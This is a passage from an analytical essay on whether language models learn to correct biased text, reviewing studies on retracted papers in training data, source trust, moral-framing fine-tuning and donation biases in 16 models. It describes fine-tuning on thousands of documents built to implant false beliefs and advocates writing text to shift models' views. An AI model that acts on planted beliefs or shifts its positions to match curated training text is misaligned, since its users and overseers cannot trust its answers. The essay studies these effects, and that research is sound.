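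Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers that *OLMo-Detect* also lists among OLMo 2's sources, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, roughly one in three of those he looked for. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The information was available elsewhere, as the public index OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 retracted papers in a separate sample as retracted. Researchers overlook retraction notices too, since later work cited 53% of the papers in that sample at least a year after their retraction.

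Gracia then tested whether labels help models choose the corrected wording. He showed five models the faulty and corrected wording of 59 passages side by side and asked which one applied. They picked the corrected wording 53% of the time, close to chance, and naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly answered "B" regardless of which wording was in that position. When each wording came with its date and a note identifying it as the original or a corrigendum, the models chose correctly 93% of the time, and the four larger ones almost always did. This test was easy because the label practically gave away the answer. The label was also in the question, so the test does not show whether labels in training text would change what a model learns from the error.

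The models were also unreliable when shown neither wording. In more than half of their answers to questions about the 59 passages, they gave neither version. When they gave one, it was the faulty version 45% of the time. Gracia's own check does not support the training text as the explanation. He compared a legal model, whose training collection included EurlexResources, with the general model it was developed from. He had predicted that the legal model would favour the faulty wording more often, by at least five percentage points. The legal model favoured it in 53.0% of pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference well within chance.

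Gracia reports other weaknesses in the study. One AI model, Claude, did nearly all the reading and judging. Gracia had planned for a lawyer to review how serious the errors were, but instead used two other AI systems, which could see the earlier verdicts, and a law student, who checked only a few examples. Six of his control checks failed, including the first check on the search behind the 95.5%. That search got 24 of 30 cases right, and it passed on 30 new cases after he changed its rule. He also co-founded Loxyn, which develops the instrument he used and sells related tools, so he stands to gain if businesses worry about such errors. I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, but the datasets are public, so anyone can search them for the errors.

 

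Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, found that three freely downloadable models each recognized between 12% and 18% of the retractions of 161 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. He gave each model the paper's title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted it. A widely publicized retraction should be easier than others for a model to connect to its paper, because many web pages will have discussed both together.

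The models had some information about retractions and were not just guessing. They wrongly labelled ordinary papers as retracted only about 0.1% of the time, and all three identified the same 14 retracted papers, when chance would predict an overlap of fewer than one. But they usually gave wrong reasons for the retraction, and when they missed one, they often answered that nothing in the title or abstract mentioned it. Thelwall thinks the training data probably included news of the retractions several times, and suggests that this information was either lost or stored in a form that a title and abstract rarely retrieve. He used a single prompt and models with no web access, so a chatbot that looks papers up may do much better.

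The models could not make up for this by finding bad papers themselves. Thelwall tested whether they could detect clear errors in the methods of ordinary published papers, and one model flagged at least 97% of the papers it judged in each journal. That is too many for its answers to help identify the papers that journals have withdrawn.

### Moral corrections have no register

Corrections to laws and scientific papers are an imperfect guide to corrections of famine stories. The EU decides the text of its laws and a journal decides whether to withdraw a paper, so both have an official answer and a list of corrections. Gracia proposes attaching a field to each document that points to its correction, which is easy when such a list exists. Nobody keeps a list of demeaning photographs. If somebody started one, people would dispute the entries, and training text contains their side too. It may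 include A. C. C. Thompson's letter calling Douglass's book false, and no official body has ruled between the letter and the book.

In other ways moral critique has better prospects. Corrigenda have few casual readers, but people have shared and argued about Wainaina's essay for two decades. Removing duplicates from training data reduces the number of reprints but not the discussion. Critique also tends to state the belief it corrects. Douglass describes the belief that slaves sang because they were happy before he explains why it is wrong, so a model trained on the passage gets the error and the correction together. He also corrects a belief that appeared in many texts, whereas a corrigendum replaces a few words in one, so the number of those texts that link to his book would be a poor measure of his success.

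This advantage is smallest for omissions. A report that describes a crisis near the bottom of CARE's ranking may not mention that earlier reports left it out.

### An illustration with a thousand distortions

The table follows 1,000 distortions through the chain, using invented numbers to show how losses multiply. Only the final rate, 20%, is close to a measured one. Gracia found some mention of the retraction in peS2o for 21% of retracted papers, though that may be a poor guide to moral critique.

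| Stage | Distortions left | Share getting through |
|---|---|---|
| All distortions | 1,000 | |
| Someone placed to know notices | 300 | 30% |
| Someone writes a correction | 100 | 33% |
| The correction is online for developers to collect | 60 | 60% |
| Filters keep it | 40 | 67% |
| Something links it to what it corrects | about 8 | 20% |

On these numbers, 900 of the 1,000 distortions drop out before anyone writes anything down, and developers cannot recover those by changing their filters. Among the steps developers control, improving linking would help most. Perfect linking would raise the final number from 8 to 40, while perfect filters would raise it to 12.

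The table understates the chances for well-known distortions because it counts only one correction of each. A written correction in this example has an 8% chance of ending up online, kept and linked. If ten people corrected the same distortion and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be about 57%. Their chances are not really independent, though, because all ten would fail if they wrote in a language that the developer excludes.

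This estimate is too high for people who are at a disadvantage at every step. Suppose distortions about the southern district are half as likely to get through each of the five steps, for example because fewer outsiders visit and fewer residents can write for publication. Halving all five rates divides the result by 32, so there would be, on average, one linked correction for every 4,000 distortions about the south.

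## How a language model learns from biased text and its critics

Suppose the sister's essay about the kitchen passes every filter and a developer trains a model on it. Claim (c) holds only if the model treats the essay as a correction of the airstrip stories and not just as more text.

### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining adjusts a model to make one number, the *loss*, as small as possible. For a text of *N* tokens, the loss is

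*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the token in position *t*, *p* is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it, and Σ adds up the results for all positions. A token given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, while one given a probability near 0 adds a lot. The formula compares the model's predictions only with the text as written, so the loss doesn't measure whether the writer was right or fair.

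A language model minimizes its average training loss by predicting a slant exactly as often as it follows a given opening in the training text. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the documents with the same opening line go on to repeat a slant and the others criticize it. If we treat the rest of each document as a single prediction and the model gives the slant a probability *p*, its average loss is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*). Setting the derivative to zero gives *q*/*p* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is true only when *p* equals *q*.

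Suppose that of 1,000 documents about a famine, 980 portray the victims as helpless and 20 criticize that portrayal. Eighteen of the critiques open by questioning how newspapers cover famines. Two of the slanted documents open the same way, perhaps because they are columns that complain about the coverage and then repeat the same portrayal.

| Opening | Slanted texts | Critiques | Best prediction for the slant |
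|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Any other | 978 | 2 | 99.8% |
| All openings | 980 | 20 | 98% |

The model has learned the correction in the sense that it will usually produce one after a critical opening. But a charity worker who wants a fundraising letter will probably write a prompt that looks like an ordinary appeal, and the model will then continue with the slant. Pretraining would even penalize a model for producing the correction more often than the training text does. If the slant follows 10% of critical openings, a model that gave it a probability of 1% would have an average loss of 0.47 there (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.33 for a model that gave it 10%.

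Adding more critiques of the same kind barely changes what the model predicts after a non-critical opening. With 200 critiques instead of 20, and the same share of critical openings, the predicted probability of the slant would fall only from 99.8% to 98%. Twenty reports that opened like any other famine story and then showed people running kitchens would also lower it to 98%. On this simple model, a correction changes the default most when it starts like the texts it corrects, which is easier for reporting than for critique.

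The example treats the model as a perfect record of frequencies. Most openings appear only once in a real model's training text, so the model has to generalize from similar ones, and the formula does not determine how. Post-training can also change which continuation an assistant favours, including when it decides whom to help.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether truth has an advantage in pretraining, as it might if true statements fit together better than false ones. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% expected from copying frequencies. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule,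 the correct solution had no advantage, including in models with up to three billion parameters.

Frequency had a strong effect. When the consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model favoured it in 72% of the pairs that Krestnikov compared. When the rule supplied 80%, that figure rose to 90%. Another consistent rule, which introduced an error only in the first step of a calculation, fared slightly worse against the truth, and Krestnikov could not fully explain why.

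These were small models doing school mathematics, and he makes no claims about commercial ones. But the result counts against the reply, because a stereotype is more like the consistent rule than like random error. When hundreds of journalists independently show famine victims as helpless, they all make the same predictable mistake.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model could do better than counting documents if it learned that some sources are more reliable than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that this can happen without anyone designing it. They gave famous people made-up names and *fine-tuned* a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. The texts were statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", together with questions and answers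 about the people under their made-up names. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters, standing for its source. Statements from the first source always matched the answers, and statements from the second never did.

The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, this time without any questions or answers. When they asked about the new names, the model relied more on statements from the source that had been reliable before. The second round of training did not reward this, so the model had learned something about the source and applied it to new claims.

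This is the most encouraging evidence for the reply, since a model that treated the sister as reliable could give her single essay more weight than many airstrip stories. The effect was small, though it grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call their datasets toy ones, and real writers are never perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. On one test, the model relied more on a source it had never seen before than on the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

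A source counted as reliable in that experiment if its statements helped to predict other text. This is a problem for a critic whom most other texts contradict. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people. The model favoured newspaper-style biographies over social-media-style ones 61% of the time, and over novel-style ones 64% of the time. To find out where such preferences come from, they invented newspapers and varied how many other documents agreed with each. The model came to prefer the newspaper that agreed with the majority, even for people on whom the documents had no majority view. When the newspapers had equal support, it had almost no preference.

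Most of the famine archive agrees with the airstrip reporter, so the sister and the journalist who reached the south are both outnumbered. The sister is at a further disadvantage if she writes informally on a blog. The journalist has better prospects because she writes in newspaper style, and other texts may have confirmed her earlier reports on elections or floods. That record could make her more credible on the famine, but neither experiment tested whether trust carries over from one subject to another.

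In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 AI-written documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F. Rewriting the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to none made no difference to how far the model accepted them. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened acceptance on some tests, but it mattered more that the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly.

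The disagreement with Krasheninnikov and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. Their strings perfectly indicated reliability within a small dataset, while a university's name in a document about baking is a weak indicator. But the names of real newspapers and charities are weak indicators too, so the larger model's insensitivity to source names seems closer to what happens in practice.

Slocum and colleagues also found that the model usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents before it accepted a false claim. Using many kinds of document made little difference to its answers to direct questions about the claim, but made it much more likely to apply the claim to related problems. If moral corrections work in the same way, two decades of argument about Wainaina's essay should affect a model more than thousands of copies of it, and a single essay about a kitchen may have very little effect.

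### Marking the source

Developers could also tell the model where each document came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way performed as well on average as an ordinary one trained on 50% more text.

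The labels also gave users some control over the finished model. It answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made toxic text less likely. Scrambled addresses also worked in training, so the main benefit seems to come from grouping documents by source rather than from what the addresses mean.

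In the famine example, a source label works like another kind of opening. A developer could use it to ask for an answer in the manner of the sister's website, but somebody would have to know to choose her website, because the label doesn't show the model that she is right.

Models already respond to the apparent credibility of a source named in the prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models followed an expert or reference work far more often than a user's own opinion, and followed a source more as its stated record of accuracy improved. The claims in these tests were false, so a model that accepts a correction because of its source label can accept an error for the same reason. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for judging sources, found that models struggled with the task. One possible reason it gives is that models rarely see several documents on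 the same subject together during training. It suggests that training with source labels might help.

It also matters whose idea of credibility the model has learned. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text treat some news outlets as more credible than others, broadly in line with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. The study covers only eight outlets and describes those ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A small radio station in the famine district would probably have no rating.

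### Why some biased text may help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, give developers a reason to keep some slanted texts in the training data rather than remove them all. They trained models with one billion parameters on the same amount of clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan. When 4chan supplied 10% of the training text, the base model's toxicity score rose from 41 to 50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

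However, later correction worked better on that model. After training on examples of preferred and rejected answers, it scored 27, compared with 39 for the model that had seen only clean text. The researchers also tried *steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. Weak steering lowered the scores to 16 and 36 respectively, with little loss of general ability in either model. The benefit was largest when toxic text made up about 10% of the training data and shrank when they added more.

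Their explanation is that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it without disturbing much else. By the same reasoning, a model trained on many demeaning famine appeals and their critics might learn clearly what a demeaning appeal is, and post-training could then teach it not to write one. This version of the reply is plausible, and it doesn't require the model to learn from pretraining whether the appeals or their critics are right.

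But somebody still has to decide what to suppress and find examples of it. This is fairly easy with abuse on 4chan and harder with a polite appeal that shows only helpless children. It is harder still with the southern district, because if nobody wrote about the place, the training text may contain no pattern to suppress.

### Predicting a text and agreeing with it

Some advocates already write with language models in mind. Volunteers called Pro-Animal Wikipedians add sourced passages on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles about companies, politicians and institutions. In 2026, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck fine-tuned one copy of a one-billion-parameter model on 118 of these passages and another copy on 118 ordinary Wikipedia passages. They measured each copy's *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so a lower number means better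 prediction. Perplexity on the animal-welfare text was 11.9 before fine-tuning. It fell to 8.4 in the copy trained on the animal-welfare passages and rose to 12.4 in the copy trained on ordinary ones.

They also estimated how much each passage influenced the model's predictions. The volunteers' edits made up all ten of the most influential passages for questions about animal welfare, but only about five of the top ten for other questions about the same companies and institutions. The edits that most consistently ranked highest gave specific commitments, names and dates, such as a restaurant chain's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens.

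These results show that a model learns from such passages, but getting better at predicting a text does not mean agreeing with it. An abolitionist who spent years reading slaveholders' letters would also get better at predicting such letters.

In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) found evidence in their own follow-up work that a model had learned vocabulary rather than an opinion. Passages with moral vocabulary had seemed to lower the model's perplexity on questions about animal welfare, but the effect nearly disappeared when they compared passages that used the same animal-welfare words.

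They therefore designed a test of opinion. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, with 100 pairs for each of ten features of style. The two passages in a pair were meant to differ only in that feature. For example, one passage says there is a moral duty to free an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, and its partner says there is a protocol for doing so. They fine-tuned some copies of base models on the passages with a feature and other copies on the passages without it. Then they used 50 questions to measure how strongly each copy preferred a pro-welfare answer to one that acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. The two answers to each question used nearly the same animal-welfare words.

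The table shows how much each feature changed that preference, measured in average log-probability per token. Before fine-tuning, the preference was 0.77 in the smaller model and 0.59 in the larger one.

| Feature of the training passages | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
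| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative language | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events in the present | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model picks up a position from text that asserts it, but learns only the scene from text that describes one. Taken at face value, this finding favours critique, which makes moral judgements openly. Careful reporting would do worst, because it hedges and describes. Testimony would have mixed effects, since it often tells an emotional story in concrete detail. Writing like Douglass's sentence about laying his pen in the cracks in his feet would, on these results, slightly weaken a model's concern.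 Researchers have found roughly the reverse in human readers, who tend to respond more to an absorbing story than to an argument.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the results. Some of the passages that strengthened the pro-welfare preference don't assert any position on animal welfare. One praises a crew member's competence, and another says that sensors have conclusively confirmed an animal's presence. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-welfare answers in their test were slightly more declarative and that the alternatives made more concessions, so a model trained on confident prose may simply have learned to prefer confident answers. The results from the larger model also count against their explanation, because certainty had almost no effect while hedging had a clear one, even though the two features are nearly opposites.

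The test provides even less evidence about testimony. In the first-person example, the crew member who opens the vent is the narrator, because the animal that suffers cannot write its own account. Changing "the crew member" to "I" reproduces only a small part of what makes the sister's essay testimony.

The fine-tuning was also very light, with 100 passages of about 140 characters for each copy. Both models already preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions before this training, and most of the smaller model's copies ended up with a weaker preference than they started with. Brazilek works for an organization called Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, and the paper ends with advice to people who write about animal welfare. The results may still be right, and the data are public, but the experiments need to be repeated by people without that aim, on larger models and with passages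 about distant humans.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, provide better evidence on first-person writing. They trained ten models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on a few hundred brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set of reactions came from one belief, such as being incapable or being lovable, but hardly any named it. After training, the models chose answers that fitted the belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, on kinds of question the training had not covered. Models trained on reactions from someone who felt incapable were also more likely to say "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer.

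So a model can absorb a belief that a text never asserts, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to assert rather than describe. It can also do so from reports about other people. When Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences as the thoughts of a man called Sam, one model shifted by 16.5 points, compared with 22 when the sentences were its own replies. Grammatical person does not explain the difference, because first-person entries in a diary-like record had a smaller effect than the reports about Sam.

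This supports the reply, since the sister's essay could convey that her mother's neighbours are capable people without stating it. But airstrip stories that quote only desperate people could convey the opposite in the same way. Each training set also reflected only one belief, and mixing in reactions that reflected another belief weakened the effect more than mixing in neutral reactions did. Pretraining would mix the sister's essay with all the airstrip stories, so the essay would probably change the model much less than these experiments suggest.

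## Whether models that know about a bias avoid it

Claim (c) also requires that a correction a model can state affects the model's behavior when nobody has asked about the bias, for example when a charity worker wants help dividing a famine budget.

Models can act on a moral correction when a prompt asks them to. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models with post-training relied less on stereotypes if the prompt told them to avoid stereotyping. In one test, about admitting students to a law course, the largest model went from slightly disfavouring Black students to slightly favouring them when it was given the instruction and asked to reason first. Those models are long out of date, and the experimenters supplied the instruction. It is less clear what a model does when it knows about a bias but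 isn't told to correct for it.

### Rokia and sixteen models

The identifiable victim effect is a good test case because psychologists have written about it for decades, so the training text of any recent model will describe it many times. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) gave versions of the Rokia experiment to 16 models from nine developers. Raiyan told the models that they had earned $5 for completing a survey and could give any whole number of dollars to charity. The money was imaginary. The prompt then either described Rokia or another named child, or gave figures on hunger in four African countries. Across ten broadly similar experiments, Raiyan collected 51,955 usable answers.

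In the first experiment, the models gave an average of $4.06 to the named child and $3.79 in response to the figures, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. That is about twice the 0.10 that Lee and Feeley found in people, and Maier and colleagues' later replication found no effect. So the models may have a bias that human donors mostly lack. They could have learned it from charity appeals, or from psychologists' descriptions of how donors behave, in which case writing about the bias helped to spread it.

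The pooled figure may be too high. An appendix splits the same answers by *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The effect was 0.24 at the lowest temperature and 0.10 at a moderate one, and about three quarters of the answers came from the moderate setting. Weighting the two effects by number of answers gives roughly 0.13. Raiyan weighted models equally instead, which may explain some of the gap between this estimate and the pooled figure.

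Individual models differed far more than the average suggests.

| Model | Average gift to a named child | Average gift in response to figures | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, base model | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
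| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Raiyan concludes from the two Llama rows that post-training amplifies the bias. The effect was 0.47 before *instruction tuning*, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, and 1.38 after it. In dollars, though, the gap grew only from 86 cents to 99. The effect tripled mainly because the tuned model's answers varied much less. The tuned model also gave the named child the full $5 every time, so its gap might have been wider with more money to give. The only other matched pair can't settle the question, because the smaller tuned model gave $5 to everyone and the smaller base model often failed to answer in the required format. The Llama comparison therefore shows that post-training made one model favour the named child more predictably,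 but it is hard to tell whether the model also favoured her more strongly.

Besides naming her, Rokia's appeal includes a statement that any gift will go to her and change her life for the better. The statistical appeal describes hunger but not what a gift would do. A donor who prefers a known result could therefore defend giving more to Rokia.

Other patterns are harder to defend. The models gave an average of $3.29 when one child was starving and $2.38 when three million were, although the one child had a name, so the cases differed in more than number. But the models did not simply copy the textbook account of human donors. Kogut and Ritov had reported that identifying victims raises gifts to one child but not to a group of eight. Identifying victims raised the models' gifts to the group slightly more than their gifts to one child, and eight fully described children received about the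 same amount as one, roughly $3.59.

### A lesson that widened the gap

Raiyan's second experiment bears most directly on claim (c). Half of the prompts included the short lesson on the identifiable victim effect that Small, Loewenstein and Slovic had given to people. With the lesson, gifts to the named child did not change, but gifts in response to the figures fell by $0.18, so the gap between them grew from $0.36 to $0.54.

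This result is closer to the opposite of what happened with people, who gave less to Rokia after the lesson, although Raiyan describes it as a close replication. In both cases, teaching about the bias did not help the larger group.

The models apparently already knew about the identifiable victim effect. Raiyan reports that they identified and defined it correctly about 94.5% of the time when asked directly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question names the effect and asks whether the model is aware of it, but doesn't ask for a definition. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would do well. Still, the models can almost certainly explain such a famous finding in psychology.

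The paper contradicts itself on whether the lesson reduced the effect. A summary table lists teaching among the remedies and shows the effect falling from 0.35 to 0.19, but the gap between average gifts grew by half. Gifts to the larger group also fell by 0.19 standard deviations, so the table's 0.19 may be that figure, entered by mistake. The averages are the better guide because they agree with the paper's statistical test.

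The rest of the prompt poses a more serious problem. In every experiment after the first, Raiyan told the model that it was a participant in a behavioural economics study and should answer "honestly as a person would". The lesson then told it that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. A model that followed the instruction and believed the lesson ought to favour the named child more than before, because it had just learned how a person would answer. This could explain much of the result without any failure to apply a correction. The first experiment included prompts that gave the model no role, or the role of an adviser, but the headline result pools them all.

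The third experiment is stronger evidence against the reply, because one version of its lesson stated which way to correct the bias. That version described the preference for identifiable victims as irrational and instructed the model to be consistent and to give where the money would do the most good. The model still gave more to the named child. The effect was 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 after two versions that only described how people behave, and these differences are within chance. But the instruction to be rational conflicted with the instruction to answer as a person would, and it isn't obvious which one a model should follow.

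In the second experiment, one model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave less to the named child after the lesson without giving less to the larger group. Raiyan suggests that it may have genuinely corrected itself. But it had shown no preference for the named child in the first experiment, so it may have had little bias to correct.

### Reasoning about welfare per dollar

Asking a model to reason before it answers usually improves its mathematics, and might also help it recall relevant information about a bias. Raiyan compared three versions of this request with no request across 8,238 trials.

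| What the prompt asked the model to think through | Named child | Figures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 |
| The situation, the gift's impact, how many people it could help, and the most effective use of the money | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 |
| The victims' feelings, suffering and daily life | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 |
| Lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 |

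The general request raised the effect from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations. The request about welfare reduced it to a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Raiyan thinks step-by-step reasoning lets sympathy build on itself, with each sentence about the child leading to a more sympathetic one. This is a guess, since the study didn't analyse the models' written reasoning. A more ordinary explanation is that a model asked to consider the impact of a gift finds a promised impact in Rokia's appeal but none in the figures.

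The welfare request closed the gap by raising both kinds of gift, which is more encouraging than the fact that the gap closed. Compared with no request, the models gave 15 cents more to Rokia, the named child, and 40 cents more in response to the figures. The human students who learned about the bias had narrowed the gap by giving less to the named child. The welfare request is the only correction in these results that helped the people whom the bias had disadvantaged without reducing gifts to Rokia.

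However, the remedy depends on the wording of the request. The general request also mentioned how many people a gift could help and the most effective use of the money. A careful charity worker might well write something similar, which would produce a larger bias than leaving it out.

These results allow two readings. The first is that the models know the correction but don't apply it. They can explain the effect, but a reminder doesn't reduce it, and even an instruction to be consistent barely does. We would expect this if they had learned to produce corrections mainly when a text opens critically.

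On the second reading, the correction works once a prompt elicits the right reasoning. The welfare request doesn't mention the identifiable victim effect or include figures on what a dollar buys. The models must have learned to weigh such things from their training, which included plenty of writing by economists, philosophers and charity evaluators. Some models may even use this reasoning without such a prompt. Raiyan takes the reversed effects in GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 as a sign that they learned a utilitarian preference in training.

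The reversed effects are weak evidence that models avoid a bias they know about. At the lowest temperature, GPT-5.2 showed the usual effect, giving $4.20 to the named child and $3.80 in response to the figures. At the moderate setting, it gave $3.00 and $4.00. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 each showed a reversal at one setting and no difference at the other. GPT-OSS-120B changed in the opposite direction, from a slight preference for the larger group to one of the study's largest preferences for the named child. A settled view about whose need counts shouldn't depend on how randomly the model chooses its words. Gemini 3.1 Pro, then its developer's flagship, also showed a large effect in the usual direction, so strong models can still have the bias.

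The second reading still better describes what the models are *able* to do, while the first better describes what they do without guidance, which is what claim (c) is about. To guide them, whoever writes the prompt has to know that the case calls for thinking about welfare per dollar, and someone who knows that already has most of the correction. The prompt writer must also accept that total welfare is the right standard, which many moral philosophers don't. Raiyan ran these tests in March and April 2026, and several of the developers have since released newer models that may need less guidance.

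### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Preferring a named child is at most a small part of mediated moral bias. A preference for some countries over others would matter more, and Raiyan's last experiment found a mild one. The models gave an average of $4.08 to a sick girl in Appalachia and $3.80 to a sick girl in Mali, even though the prompt described the Malian girl as thinner. When the prompts gave only figures, the difference was 8 cents. Raiyan attributes most of the gap between the two girls to GPT-OSS-20B, which gave them $4.53 and $2.76, but that model accounts for only about 40% of the gap if all 16 models count equally.

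Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. They calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This is the reverse of the preference for the American child that the pattern of news coverage would suggest.

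They never asked GPT-4o for such a number. They described two states of the world, such as some number of lives saved in each of two countries, and told the model to reply only "A" or "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options. Then they looked for *utilities*, numerical scores that would best explain the choices, using the model

*P*(A over B) = Φ((*μ*<sub>A</sub> − *μ*<sub>B</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>A</sub>² + *σ*<sub>B</sub>²)).

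Here *μ* is an outcome's average utility, *σ* is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model should choose each half of the time. They fitted a curve for each country, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the utility of saving *N* lives there. The exchange rate between two countries is the pair of numbers of lives at which their curves give equal utility.

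The logarithm makes these rates very sensitive to *a* and *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the rate between them is *e* raised to the power (*b*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>)/*a*. Suppose, as an invented example, that their values of *b* differ by 1. If *a* is also 1, one life in the favoured country is worth 2.7 in the other. If *a* is a quarter, so that the number of people saved has less effect on the model's choices, one life is worth 55. Ten Americans for one Japanese could therefore reflect a strong preference between nations, or a slight one in a model whose choices barely depend on how many people are saved.

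If the ranking is real, one explanation is overcorrection. Training text contains decades of complaints that Western media undervalue lives in poor countries, and a model trained on them might go beyond equality, as Ganguli and colleagues' largest model did with law students. This explanation fits Pakistan reasonably well but not Japan, which is rich and rarely described as a country whose dead the world ignores. Critics of unequal coverage also ask for lives to count equally, so a model that had correctly learned their position would not value lives in one country above those in another.

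Post-training could also be responsible, if raters or written guidelines rewarded answers that sided with poorer countries. Mazeika and colleagues lean towards pretraining, because large models from different developers have similar general preferences and are trained on overlapping text. But developers also borrow each other's post-training methods, which would make their models' preferences similar too.

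The ranking may instead result from how the question was asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries on two scales. It again ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale that made it favour one side, but when a five-point scale offered a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in every comparison.

This is strong evidence against saying that GPT-4o simply thinks less of Americans, but it doesn't quite settle the question. A model that had learned to give the approved answer, that all lives are equal, would choose the midpoint whenever it could, and a forced choice might reveal a preference that the approved answer hides. Hume suspected that people often correct their language but not their sentiments, and the model could be doing the same when it chooses the midpoint. Mazeika and colleagues similarly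 say that the model may deny such preferences if asked outright. Also, if the model were only breaking ties in Japan's favour, the preference should disappear once many more American lives were at stake. Their exchange rate implies that it persisted, although the rate comes from a fitted curve.

In practice, it matters which kind of question the model's work resembles. If a charity asks a model whether a Pakistani life is worth more than an American one, the model will give the midpoint answer, that they are worth the same. But if the charity asks it to award a single grant to one of two hospitals, the model has no midpoint to choose, even if the charity didn't intend to remove it.

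### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

Both studies of GPT-4o used bare questions, which few users ask. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five other models to make such choices both with no task and while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script. They collected more than 1.2 million decisions.

The broad order of preference across 50 outcomes, from winning money to nuclear war, changed little between contexts. The average rank correlation between two contexts was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. The order was much less stable within the group of outcomes about saving lives in seven regions of the world. There, the correlation between the two contexts that differed most averaged 0.71, the lowest of any group, and it was 0.42 in the model Qwen3.

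Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, a simpler method than Mazeika and colleagues had used. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For one pair in ten, it was at least 22 times the lowest. The value of a life in money varied by a factor of about 1.9. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script and in none in the other contexts.

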